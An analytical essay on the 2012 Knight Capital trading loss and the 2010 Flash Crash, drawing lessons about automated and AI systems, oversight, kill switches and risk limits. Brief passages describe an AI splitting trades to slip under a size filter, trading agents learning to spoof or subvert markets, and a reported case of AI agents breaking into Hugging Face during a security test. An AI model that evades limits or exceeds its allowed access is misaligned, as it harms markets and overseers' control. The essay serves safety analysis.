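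Closing Knight's whole market-making business for a day would have cost about $2.8 million in revenue, based on the roughly $700 million it brought in during 2011. Knight lost about that much in 17 seconds of the accident, though an unnecessary shutdown might also have driven away customers.

### Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control

Two months after the accident, the SEC (2012) invited Leveson to give an opening statement at a discussion of trading technology. Allspaw reports that Leveson recalled chairing a 1992 committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software. The committee found worrying gaps even though NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain the software. Leveson concluded that no amount of effort produces perfect software. She added that in many accidents every component works as expected and the surprise comes from "the interactions among the components".

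Knight's accident fits that description only in part, because one component, Power Peg, had been broken for seven years. Leveson's broader theory fits better. She treats safety as a matter of control, exercised by every layer of an organisation from the software up to senior management. Each layer has to keep the one below it within safe limits, which requires accurate information about what that layer is doing. Accidents happen when the limits are missing or the information is wrong. Managers therefore need feedback just as automatic controls do, and Power Peg had lost its feedback in 2005.

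The SEC's findings describe a loss of information at almost every layer of Knight:

- The router never learned that the customers' orders were complete.
- The e-mails about Power Peg went to a group of employees who generally did not read them.
- Senior staff could not quickly tell what was filling the 33 Account.
- The compliance department's description of the firm's controls, drafted in September 2011, omitted the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of Knight's orders. The market-making desk that had caused a large loss that October did not appear in it until July 2012.
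- Staff who reviewed the controls disagreed about whether some of their instructions required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

In March 2012, after receiving similar statements from eight senior employees, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an innocent drafting error and that he believed the firm was complying.

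A correctly worded certificate would not have stopped any of the orders, so the error breached the rule but was hardly a cause of the accident. The incomplete description of the controls matters more, because staff had to spend much of their time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. This helps explain how a firm could review its controls repeatedly without noticing that one of its main routers had almost none.

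One difficulty with Leveson's approach is that, after any accident, an investigator can describe whatever went wrong as a missing control. Allspaw warns more generally that people who know the outcome tend to find the warning signs obvious. He asks whether the SEC's paragraph on the e-mails would read differently if Knight had received one message, or 10,000. Blaming a missing control is therefore most convincing when somebody had asked for that control before the accident. The SEC had required the capital threshold since November 2011, but nobody had asked for an alarm for the e-mails.

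### The warning of October 2011

Ten months before the accident, Knight's Lead Market Making desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million, about 4 percent of the firm's pre-tax profit for the year. The loss in August 2012 was about 61 times as large.

This sequence bears on one of the reasons for optimism in Drexler's 2019 report, which is that large failures rarely come before smaller ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and image-recognition systems failed on simple handwritten digits before they failed in self-driving cars. Drexler expects the developers of advanced AI to have seen many lesser surprises by the time a dangerous one is possible. He also predicts that they will study, avoid or tolerate patterns of unexpected failure, "but not ignore" them, meaning that they will at least know about them.

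Events at Knight followed the predicted order, but the warning helped very little because the firm only changed the quoting system and added a line to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight reacted "narrowly", with changes designed to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". The same desk made more erroneous trades in the months before July 2012.

Whether a small failure counts as a warning depends on how people classify it. Knight's fixes after October 2011 suited a problem of test data left in a live system, which would have had nothing to do with the order router that failed in August 2012. But if the problem was that nothing stopped a faulty program from trading, the August 2012 accident was the same failure on a larger scale.

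*Choosing remedies after accidents*, by Morris, Moore and Sim, offers one reason why organisations make such narrow repairs. In its experiments, many participants who had come up with an "if only" thought about an accident went on to choose remedies aimed at human error, even where such remedies were not otherwise appealing. Knight's new checklist item was such a remedy. The changes to the quoting system were technical, but just as closely tied to one mistake.

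In fairness to Knight, a firm that trades billions of dollars of shares a day will have many small errors, and it cannot redesign everything after each one. A simpler response is to ask what would have stopped the error if it had continued. Asking this in October 2011 would have led Knight to the missing capital threshold, which became compulsory the following month.

Drexler's argument also relies on failures growing gradually. Engineers build bigger aircraft over years, so the small ones have time to crash first. Software can go from no use to full use in a morning. Between 2005 and 2012 the broken Power Peg caused no losses, even small ones, because nobody was calling it, and then it was running 212 endless loops at once.

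Firms can produce the small failures deliberately by starting slowly. Each runaway order cost Knight about $48,000 a minute on average, so a trial with a single order on each of the eight servers would have revealed the fault for perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Drexler himself says that safety during rapid change depends on "informed caution and a security mindset". Knight had several months to develop both, and an earlier expensive mistake to learn from.

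### When many programs react to one another

An organisation can at least try to control its own software, but the trouble in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came from the way many firms' programs reacted to each other. American markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour, most of it in under five minutes, before prices recovered.

Traders at first suspected a typing error. Min and Borch summarise the explanation published five months later by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. A mutual fund in Kansas City used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion. High-speed trading programs treated the selling pressure as a sign that prices would fall further, and sold too. The fall spread from futures to shares, and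 some shares traded for a penny.

Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange's computers were running slowly. Its direct data feeds, which trading firms pay for, were only about 0.008 seconds late on average, but the public feed was more than 20 seconds late for some stocks. Many firms' programs compared the two feeds and stopped trading as a precaution because the data didn't match. With fewer buyers left, prices fell further.

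Accounts differ on how much these pauses mattered. The regulators thought they were not a dominant cause. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin argued in 2017 that the data delays were a critical part of the event, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie thinks that, if they are right, the crash is an example of individually prudent behaviour producing collective turmoil. American authorities added another explanation in 2015, when they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market that day with orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. These explanations are compatible, since several causes could have acted together on a market already under pressure.

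Stop-loss orders, which sell a holding automatically when its price falls to a set level, are a sensible precaution, but they can also set off a chain reaction. Suppose a share trades at $20.00, five firms have set stop-loss orders at $19.90, $19.80, $19.70, $19.60 and $19.50, and each firm's sale pushes the price down by 10 cents. An unrelated sale that takes the price to $19.90 triggers the first order, which takes it to $19.80 and triggers the next. The price ends at $19.40, six times as far down as the original sale alone would have taken it. None of the five firms could have foreseen this, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until they trigger.

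Perrow's theory suits the Flash Crash much better than it suits Knight. In the Flash Crash, the interactions were hard to foresee, prices moved too fast for people to intervene, and at least some of the safety devices made matters worse. Min and Borch cite research that finds about fourteen smaller flash crashes on an average trading day. They therefore combine Perrow's theory with the theory of high-reliability organisations. They want trading firms to adopt the habits of such organisations, which would help prevent collapses like Knight's. But they warn that a firm's precautions can make the whole market less stable.

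Switching off all of Knight's trading at 9:35 would have protected the firm's money but removed one of the largest market makers at a busy time. Spreads on the exchange-traded funds that Knight supported widened sharply that week until other firms stepped in. A limit that blocks only the faulty router's orders would avoid most of this disruption, which is a reason to prefer precise automatic limits to a switch for the whole firm.

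Min and Borch also suggest stricter duties for market makers. Under a standard agreement at the London Stock Exchange, some of them must be present for only half of a normal trading day. A similar agreement at CME Amsterdam excuses them altogether in extreme volatility, when other traders need them most. Stricter duties would still have to let a firm withdraw when its own system fails.

Drexler warned that coupled AI services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and called for further study of how to design collections of services and how they might come to act like agents. The Flash Crash suggests that his concern should be broader, because the programs' collective behaviour was harmful even though it did not come to resemble an agent's and served nobody's purpose. Testing any one program alone would have shown it doing what its owner wanted.

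More recent safety arguments still have this gap. For example, the mathematical case that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues made for their Predictor does not cover several Predictors that interact. A guarantee about one system's motives does not extend to a group of systems that respond to each other's outputs.

Knight could have stopped its own trading by disconnecting one router, but no single trading firm could have ended the Flash Crash of 2010. Prices recovered only after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted futures trading for five seconds, which it could do because all trading in those contracts passed through it. AI services that belong to many companies may have no such central point. Drexler leaves open the choice between concentrating strong AI capabilities in a few hands, which would make central control easier, and dividing them among organisations, which could make those organisations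 more open with each other and more dependent on each other.

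## What a software fault of 2012 can show about AI systems

Programmers wrote Knight's router by hand, and few people would call it artificial intelligence, so people can dispute whether its failure is evidence about AI. Some already did in 2016, in an online discussion about whether companies would ever trust powerful AI systems with important decisions.

### The dispute of 2016

One participant offered Knight as a counterexample to the view that companies would hold back because their leaders would be blamed for an expensive mistake. Trading firms already trusted automated systems with enormous sums, the participant argued, and one of them had lost $440 million in under an hour. The participant added that a human strategist could make an equally large mistake, and that a company could supervise an AI system closely at first, like a junior employee, and give it more responsibility as it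 earned trust.

A sceptic replied that firms watch their trading systems carefully and limit them with separate risk controls. The sceptic considered the Knight loss an ordinary computer fault unrelated to AI, and said that people make equally expensive mistakes, such as typing a few extra zeros.

The two were partly answering different questions. A system's intelligence hardly matters to the question of whether firms will give automated systems the power to ruin them, and Knight did give its router that power. But it did so without noticing, because nobody at the firm had asked what a malfunction in SMARS could do. The case is therefore weak evidence that leaders will knowingly take such a risk, but better evidence that fear of blame offers little protection, since that fear only restrains people who realise they are taking a risk.

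The sceptic was wrong about Knight's controls, which could not stop the router, but the point about human slips is stronger. Citigroup's trader typed in the wrong field and entered an order 67 times as large as Knight's unwanted positions. Automatic limits blocked most of the order, so the loss was only a tenth of Knight's. That is a reason to put limits on both people and software.

The discussion then turned to whether risk controls could fail, since they are also software. The sceptic answered that a simple filter that blocks trades above a set size is easy to understand and is not an AI system. Somebody objected that an AI system would split a large trade into two, each just under the limit. The sceptic dismissed this as a worry about malicious machines of the future, but Power Peg had already done something similar without malice. It built up $6.65 billion of positions from orders of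 about 100 shares, each far too small for such a filter to block.

The sceptic's last argument was that the sophisticated part of most trading systems only predicts prices. It does not represent trades or position limits, and a much simpler program turns its predictions into orders. SMARS, which belonged to the simple part, ran after somebody had decided to trade, and it caused all the damage. A company that connects a harmless prediction system to a program that acts on its output should therefore examine the second program at least as carefully as the first.

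### What one accident can prove

Knight's loss is a single case, but it is enough to show that a system without goals can ruin a firm.

The case also gives unusually good evidence about causes, because events closely resembled an experiment to test whether the old code was responsible. For part of the morning, seven servers with the new code handled flagged orders correctly while the eighth, with the old code, did not. Then the staff put the old code back on the seven, and those servers mishandled flagged orders too.

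It contains very little information about how often such accidents happen. Suppose one person thinks that goalless trading software ruins a firm once every 10 years on average, and another thinks once every 100 years. Over 20 years, the first expects 2 such accidents and the second expects 0.2. If the accidents are independent, the chance of seeing exactly one is m × e^(−m), where m is the expected number:

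first view: 2 × e^(−2) = 0.27

second view: 0.2 × e^(−0.2) = 0.16

Although the two rates differ tenfold, one accident in 20 years is only about 1.7 times as likely on the first view as on the second, so it is weak evidence for either.

People also discuss Knight because it went badly, while the software updates that went well that week did not become case studies. Collecting more disasters does not correct this selection. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matches historical cases, from the conquest of the Inca Empire to the growth of cancers, to thirteen ways in which a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, could cause a catastrophe. Its purpose is to show that worries about such systems "track recurring failure modes", and many examples support that better than one would. But a collection of successful conquests omits the expeditions that failed, so it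 cannot show how often a small force with better technology wins.

The Knight loss also cannot show whether systems without goals are more or less dangerous than agents. That comparison requires knowing how much harm each kind of system has caused and how much work it has done. Suppose a firm's simple routers lose $1 million while handling 10 million orders, and its AI agents lose $1 million while handling 100,000. The routers lost 10 cents an order and the agents lost $10. Simple software does far more work than agents do, so it would cause many accidents even if it were much safer.

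### A failure probability of 0.98

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to get a number out of the Knight case. They start from a formula for the average loss that a firm should expect from an automated system:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when there is any.

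In the formula, a firm can reduce its expected loss either by making failures rarer or by catching them before they do damage. Srivastava and Sah argue that developers neglect the second. Under their assumptions, the probability that a failure leads to harm equals the probability that the system carries out its faulty output. That probability depends on things engineers can measure, such as how quickly somebody detects a fault and how long a kill switch takes to work.

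For Knight, they set the loss at $440 million, the automation level at 0.9 and the largest possible loss at an estimated $500 million:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, which they describe as "near-certain failure risk in the deployment process".

The calculation is wrong because it treats $440 million, the amount Knight lost on one occasion, as an expected loss. An expected loss is an average over many installations, including those in which nothing goes wrong. The same reasoning would imply that any fire that destroys a house was inevitable. If a house worth $300,000 burns down, the actual loss and the largest possible loss are both $300,000, so the formula gives a probability of 1.

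The result also changes with inputs that Srivastava and Sah could reasonably have chosen differently.

| Input changed | Implied probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None (the published calculation) | 0.98 |
| Knight's final loss of $461.1 million | 1.02 |
| A 0.85 chance that failure leads to harm, the paper's own figure for the same automation level in a lending example | 1.04 |
| An automation level of 1, which the paper's definition gives any system that makes its own decisions | 0.88 |
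| A largest possible loss of $4 billion, roughly what a full day of trading might have cost | 0.12 |

No probability can be greater than 1, so two of these results are impossible. In the table, Srivastava and Sah also mistakenly use the automation level of 0.9 as the probability that a failure leads to harm. That probability can depend on automation in the formula, but the two numbers need not be equal.

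A real estimate of the risk requires the number of comparable installations. If Knight had made 100 of them and only this one had ended in disaster, the estimated risk would be 1 percent and the average loss about $4.6 million per installation. With 1,000 installations, the figures would be 0.1 percent and about $461,000. Even if the installation of July 2012 were the only one on record, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of disaster would run from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. That range overstates what the case can show, because it assumes that somebody picked the installation for study before knowing how it would turn out.

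Srivastava and Sah call for the data they lack, namely more than 500 incidents from several industries, counts of all the deployments those incidents came from, and records of near misses. They offer Knight only as an illustration, and they concede that heavy automation may have discouraged the firm from testing, which would break their assumption that automation and testing are unrelated. Yet they repeat the 0.98 in their conclusion without these qualifications.

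They also use it to compare two remedies. Better oversight, with kill switches that act within five minutes and human approval for abnormal orders, would cut the probability of harm after a failure to an assumed 0.15. The expected loss would then be $74 million, 83 percent below the actual loss. Better testing would cut the probability of failure to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million, a 90 percent reduction.

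The 83 percent reduction comes only from the assumed fall from 0.9 to 0.15, because the probability of failure, 0.98, is the same before and after. The 90 percent reduction from better testing depends on that 0.98 being right. If the true probability of failure was 1 percent, changing it to 10 percent would make the expected loss ten times larger.

Their practical advice holds up better than their estimate of the failure probability. At their figure of 98 percent, the improved oversight would save about $368 million per installation. At 1 percent, it would save $3.75 million. They put the cost of such oversight at $1 million to $5 million a year, so even at the lower probability, a firm that updated its router twice a year would save more than it spent.

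The formula also describes Knight poorly because it treats harm as something that either happens or does not, while Knight's loss grew by an average of about $10 million a minute. At that pace, a kill switch that acted after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. The formula does not capture this benefit because it treats the size of the harm as independent of how automated the system is. Srivastava and Sah recognise the difficulty for AI agents, whose errors may build up over many actions before anyone notices.

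### What carries over to learned services

A learned service, such as a modern translation system, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Lessons from Knight apply to it where the cause of the harm did not depend on how the software was made.

Journalists and researchers have often assumed that the lessons of the Knight loss apply to AI systems. Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, uses Knight to introduce the work of Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies the threats that AI poses to the financial system. The retelling is Davey's own and is not very accurate. It repeats the story that Knight had set off its testing software, and it blames the whole loss on "one line of code", leaving out the reused flag, the missed server and the lack of limits, which are the most instructive parts of the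 case.

Wellman's own reasons for concern do not depend on those details. As Davey reports them, trading agents are hard to control because they react at unprecedented speed, are easy to copy on a large scale, act independently and adapt to their surroundings. In slides for a talk, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Wellman (2016) gives a similar list of what is special about algorithms. Knight's router was fast and easy to copy, but it did not adapt to its surroundings.

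One of the slides shows how fast trading is, using the example of a trader in New York who splits an order among several exchanges, much as SMARS did. When the first piece reaches an exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey, high-speed firms see it and race to the other exchanges to trade ahead of the remaining pieces. The race takes about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), whereas a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react. A learned service that sends payments or changes records can also act far faster than anyone can review its actions, and its mistakes can accumulate as Knight's did.

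Copies of a program share its faults, as the copies on Knight's eight servers did after the rollback, and a company can run copies of one trained model for millions of customers at once.

Power Peg was also an ability that Knight no longer wanted, and a single flag could trigger it. Developers train language models on such broad material that the models acquire abilities nobody asked for, and an unusual request may bring one out. Drexler, for example, worries about prompts that make a model play a dangerous agent. At Knight, an engineer could have listed every function on the servers and deleted the disused one. Nobody can make such a list for a large neural network or test every input. A flag has two settings, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible requests of 100 words, most of them nonsense.

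An unwanted ability becomes more dangerous each time the owner lets the service send e-mails, run programs or spend money without approval, because the service's access then becomes more like Power Peg's direct access to the market.

The gap between the tested system and the running one is, if anything, wider for AI services. Knight tested its new code on an updated server while another server ran the old code. An AI service consists of a model, its operator's standing instructions, and the databases and other programs it can use. A company can change any of these after testing the rest, and a model that behaved well under one set of instructions may behave differently under another.

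*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) puts Knight first in a list of real-world failures, ahead of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The list appears in a chapter on data quality and records of where data came from. The accident fits there because a reliable record of which version each server was running would have exposed the fault days before the launch. The book also distinguishes control over what a system can reach from control over what it may do at the moment it acts, and extends governance from the first to the second. Knight had given its router access to the market but had almost no controls on what it did there.

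Two features of the Knight case do not carry over to AI systems. Any programmer could read the Power Peg code and see that the count was missing. A flagged order would also go wrong on the old code every time, so a single test would have found the fault.

Many AI systems give different answers to the same request because the software chooses partly at random among likely answers. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one request out of 1,000. A team that tests it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of missing the mistake (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The team would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

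Irregular faults are at least less likely to pile up as Knight's did. The router's loss grew so quickly because every pass through the loop made the same error in the same direction. The most dangerous fault in a learned service would be one that testers almost never see but that occurs consistently once an unusual condition sets in. Power Peg had such a fault, triggered by the flag, and it did no damage for seven years.

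Learned services are also harder to repair. Davey recalls that after Knight's accident, an analyst at the research firm Gartner remarked that "computers do what they're told". This is roughly true of handwritten code, and a programmer could have repaired Power Peg by reconnecting its count. Developers of a learned service supply examples and scores instead of step-by-step instructions, so they have no line of code to correct. They can train the service further, but that may change how it handles other requests.

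These differences strengthen the case for limits outside the service. A ceiling on a firm's position works the same way whether the orders come from a readable loop or from a neural network that nobody understands, because it depends only on what the firm has bought and sold.

### What an agent would have done differently

Knight's router did not adapt when the staff intervened. It ran the old code again as soon as they installed it. Its one built-in way around an obstacle was to try another venue when one ran out of shares. If a single exchange had cut Knight off, the router would probably have sent its orders elsewhere, and an outsider might have mistaken this for evasion. But it could only choose among the venues Knight had connected and had no means of finding another way to trade.

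Wellman's slides describe increasingly aggressive ways a program might pursue a single goal, arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference in price between two markets. If a share costs $30 in one market and $32 in another, a program can buy in the first, sell in the second and keep $2. The simplest arbitrage program only searches for such differences. A more aggressive one widens them by deliberately moving prices. Beyond that, a program might create new opportunities by inventing financial products or splitting up markets, and the most aggressive would subvert the markets themselves.

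The slides use a chart from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to show how a Mr Coscia deliberately moved prices. He placed a genuine order to buy 17 lots of a contract at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second, he entered orders to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices. The apparent rush of sellers made the contract look likely to fall. Somebody sold him his 17 lots, and he cancelled the large orders. He then reversed the trick and sold the 17 lots at 115.88. The sequence took about six-tenths of a second. Traders call this spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States.

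In this case a person had the goal. In 2016, Wellman listed as a current question whether a program could learn such strategies automatically. Wellman and Rajan (2017), in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, expect trading agents to take the initiative more widely as they become more competent, so they want clearer legal and ethical boundaries before that happens.

Unlike Power Peg, Coscia placed orders that each helped bring about the next step, and he could have stopped if the price had not moved. Power Peg's orders lost money, and it had no way to detect the losses. An agent that aimed at profit and had access to its own results would probably have stopped buying at a loss within seconds and so avoided Knight's accident. Its failures would more likely come at other people's expense. Knight bore most of the cost of its fault and had a strong reason to end it, while the owner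 of a program that has learned to spoof makes money for as long as nobody catches it.

The danger from agents became less hypothetical in July 2026, when, according to published reports, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Knight case offers little guidance on containing such systems, because a limit that is good enough for a router may not hold against an opponent that studies it.

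AI agents can also fail as Knight's system did, because they depend on ordinary software for information about the results of their actions. If a faulty program kept reporting that a customer's order was unfilled, a competent agent trying to fill it would keep buying, and might find more shares than Power Peg did. It would stop only if it checked another source or found the numbers suspicious. A more capable agent may be better at noticing the error, but its owner cannot rely on that without testing it.

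### Ngo's case for a modest worry

AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* covers dangers that do not require AI systems to be autonomous agents with general abilities. Most of his examples involve people using AI against other people, through propaganda, permanent dictatorship or new weapons. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes a similar case, with biological weapons as its main example. A malicious expert could do great damage with a system that is very good at biology and nothing else. Knight's loss happened without a malicious person, so it shows that malfunction is another such danger, but it is not evidence for the others.

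Ngo does consider malfunction in one passage. Societies may come to depend so heavily on services such as the internet or the electricity grid that losing them would be a global catastrophe. If a single AI system ran such a service, one bug or virus could cause havoc. He thinks this problem is fairly predictable and that normal mechanisms will handle it, especially because people distrust AI and doubt that it is robust.

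The Knight case partly supports Ngo's view. The market recovered within days, investors rescued the firm, and the regulator enforced its rules, so normal mechanisms did handle the failure at the scale that concerns him.

The safeguards worked less well before the accident than after it. The SEC had described a very similar failure 21 months earlier and required automatic limits against it. Knight still had not closed the gap in its controls, even after reviewing and certifying them and losing $7.5 million to another runaway program. Distrust did not help either. People tend to distrust technology that is new and conspicuous, and Knight's staff had no particular reason to distrust an order router that had worked for years. An AI service that has run quietly for a decade may get equally little attention.

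A reader of Ngo's essay raised the related objection that the Flash Crash had already shown how fragile automated markets were. The rules adopted after the crash did not prevent another disruption on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

Ngo also debated a different danger with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, who fears that automated reasoning will gradually replace people in steering the future. Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed, although not an agent, already steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano replied that it does so no more than a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He cares whether a technology's influence grows as it improves, as it would for a system that picked its actions for their long-term effects but not for a toaster.

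By this standard, Knight's router was comparable to a toaster. With the same fault, a faster version would have lost money faster, and a version with access to more of the firm's money could have lost more. But getting better at finding cheap shares would not have given the router any influence over what happened next. The harm depended on its speed, its market access and the money available to it, all of which Knight could have limited without knowing anything about its goals.
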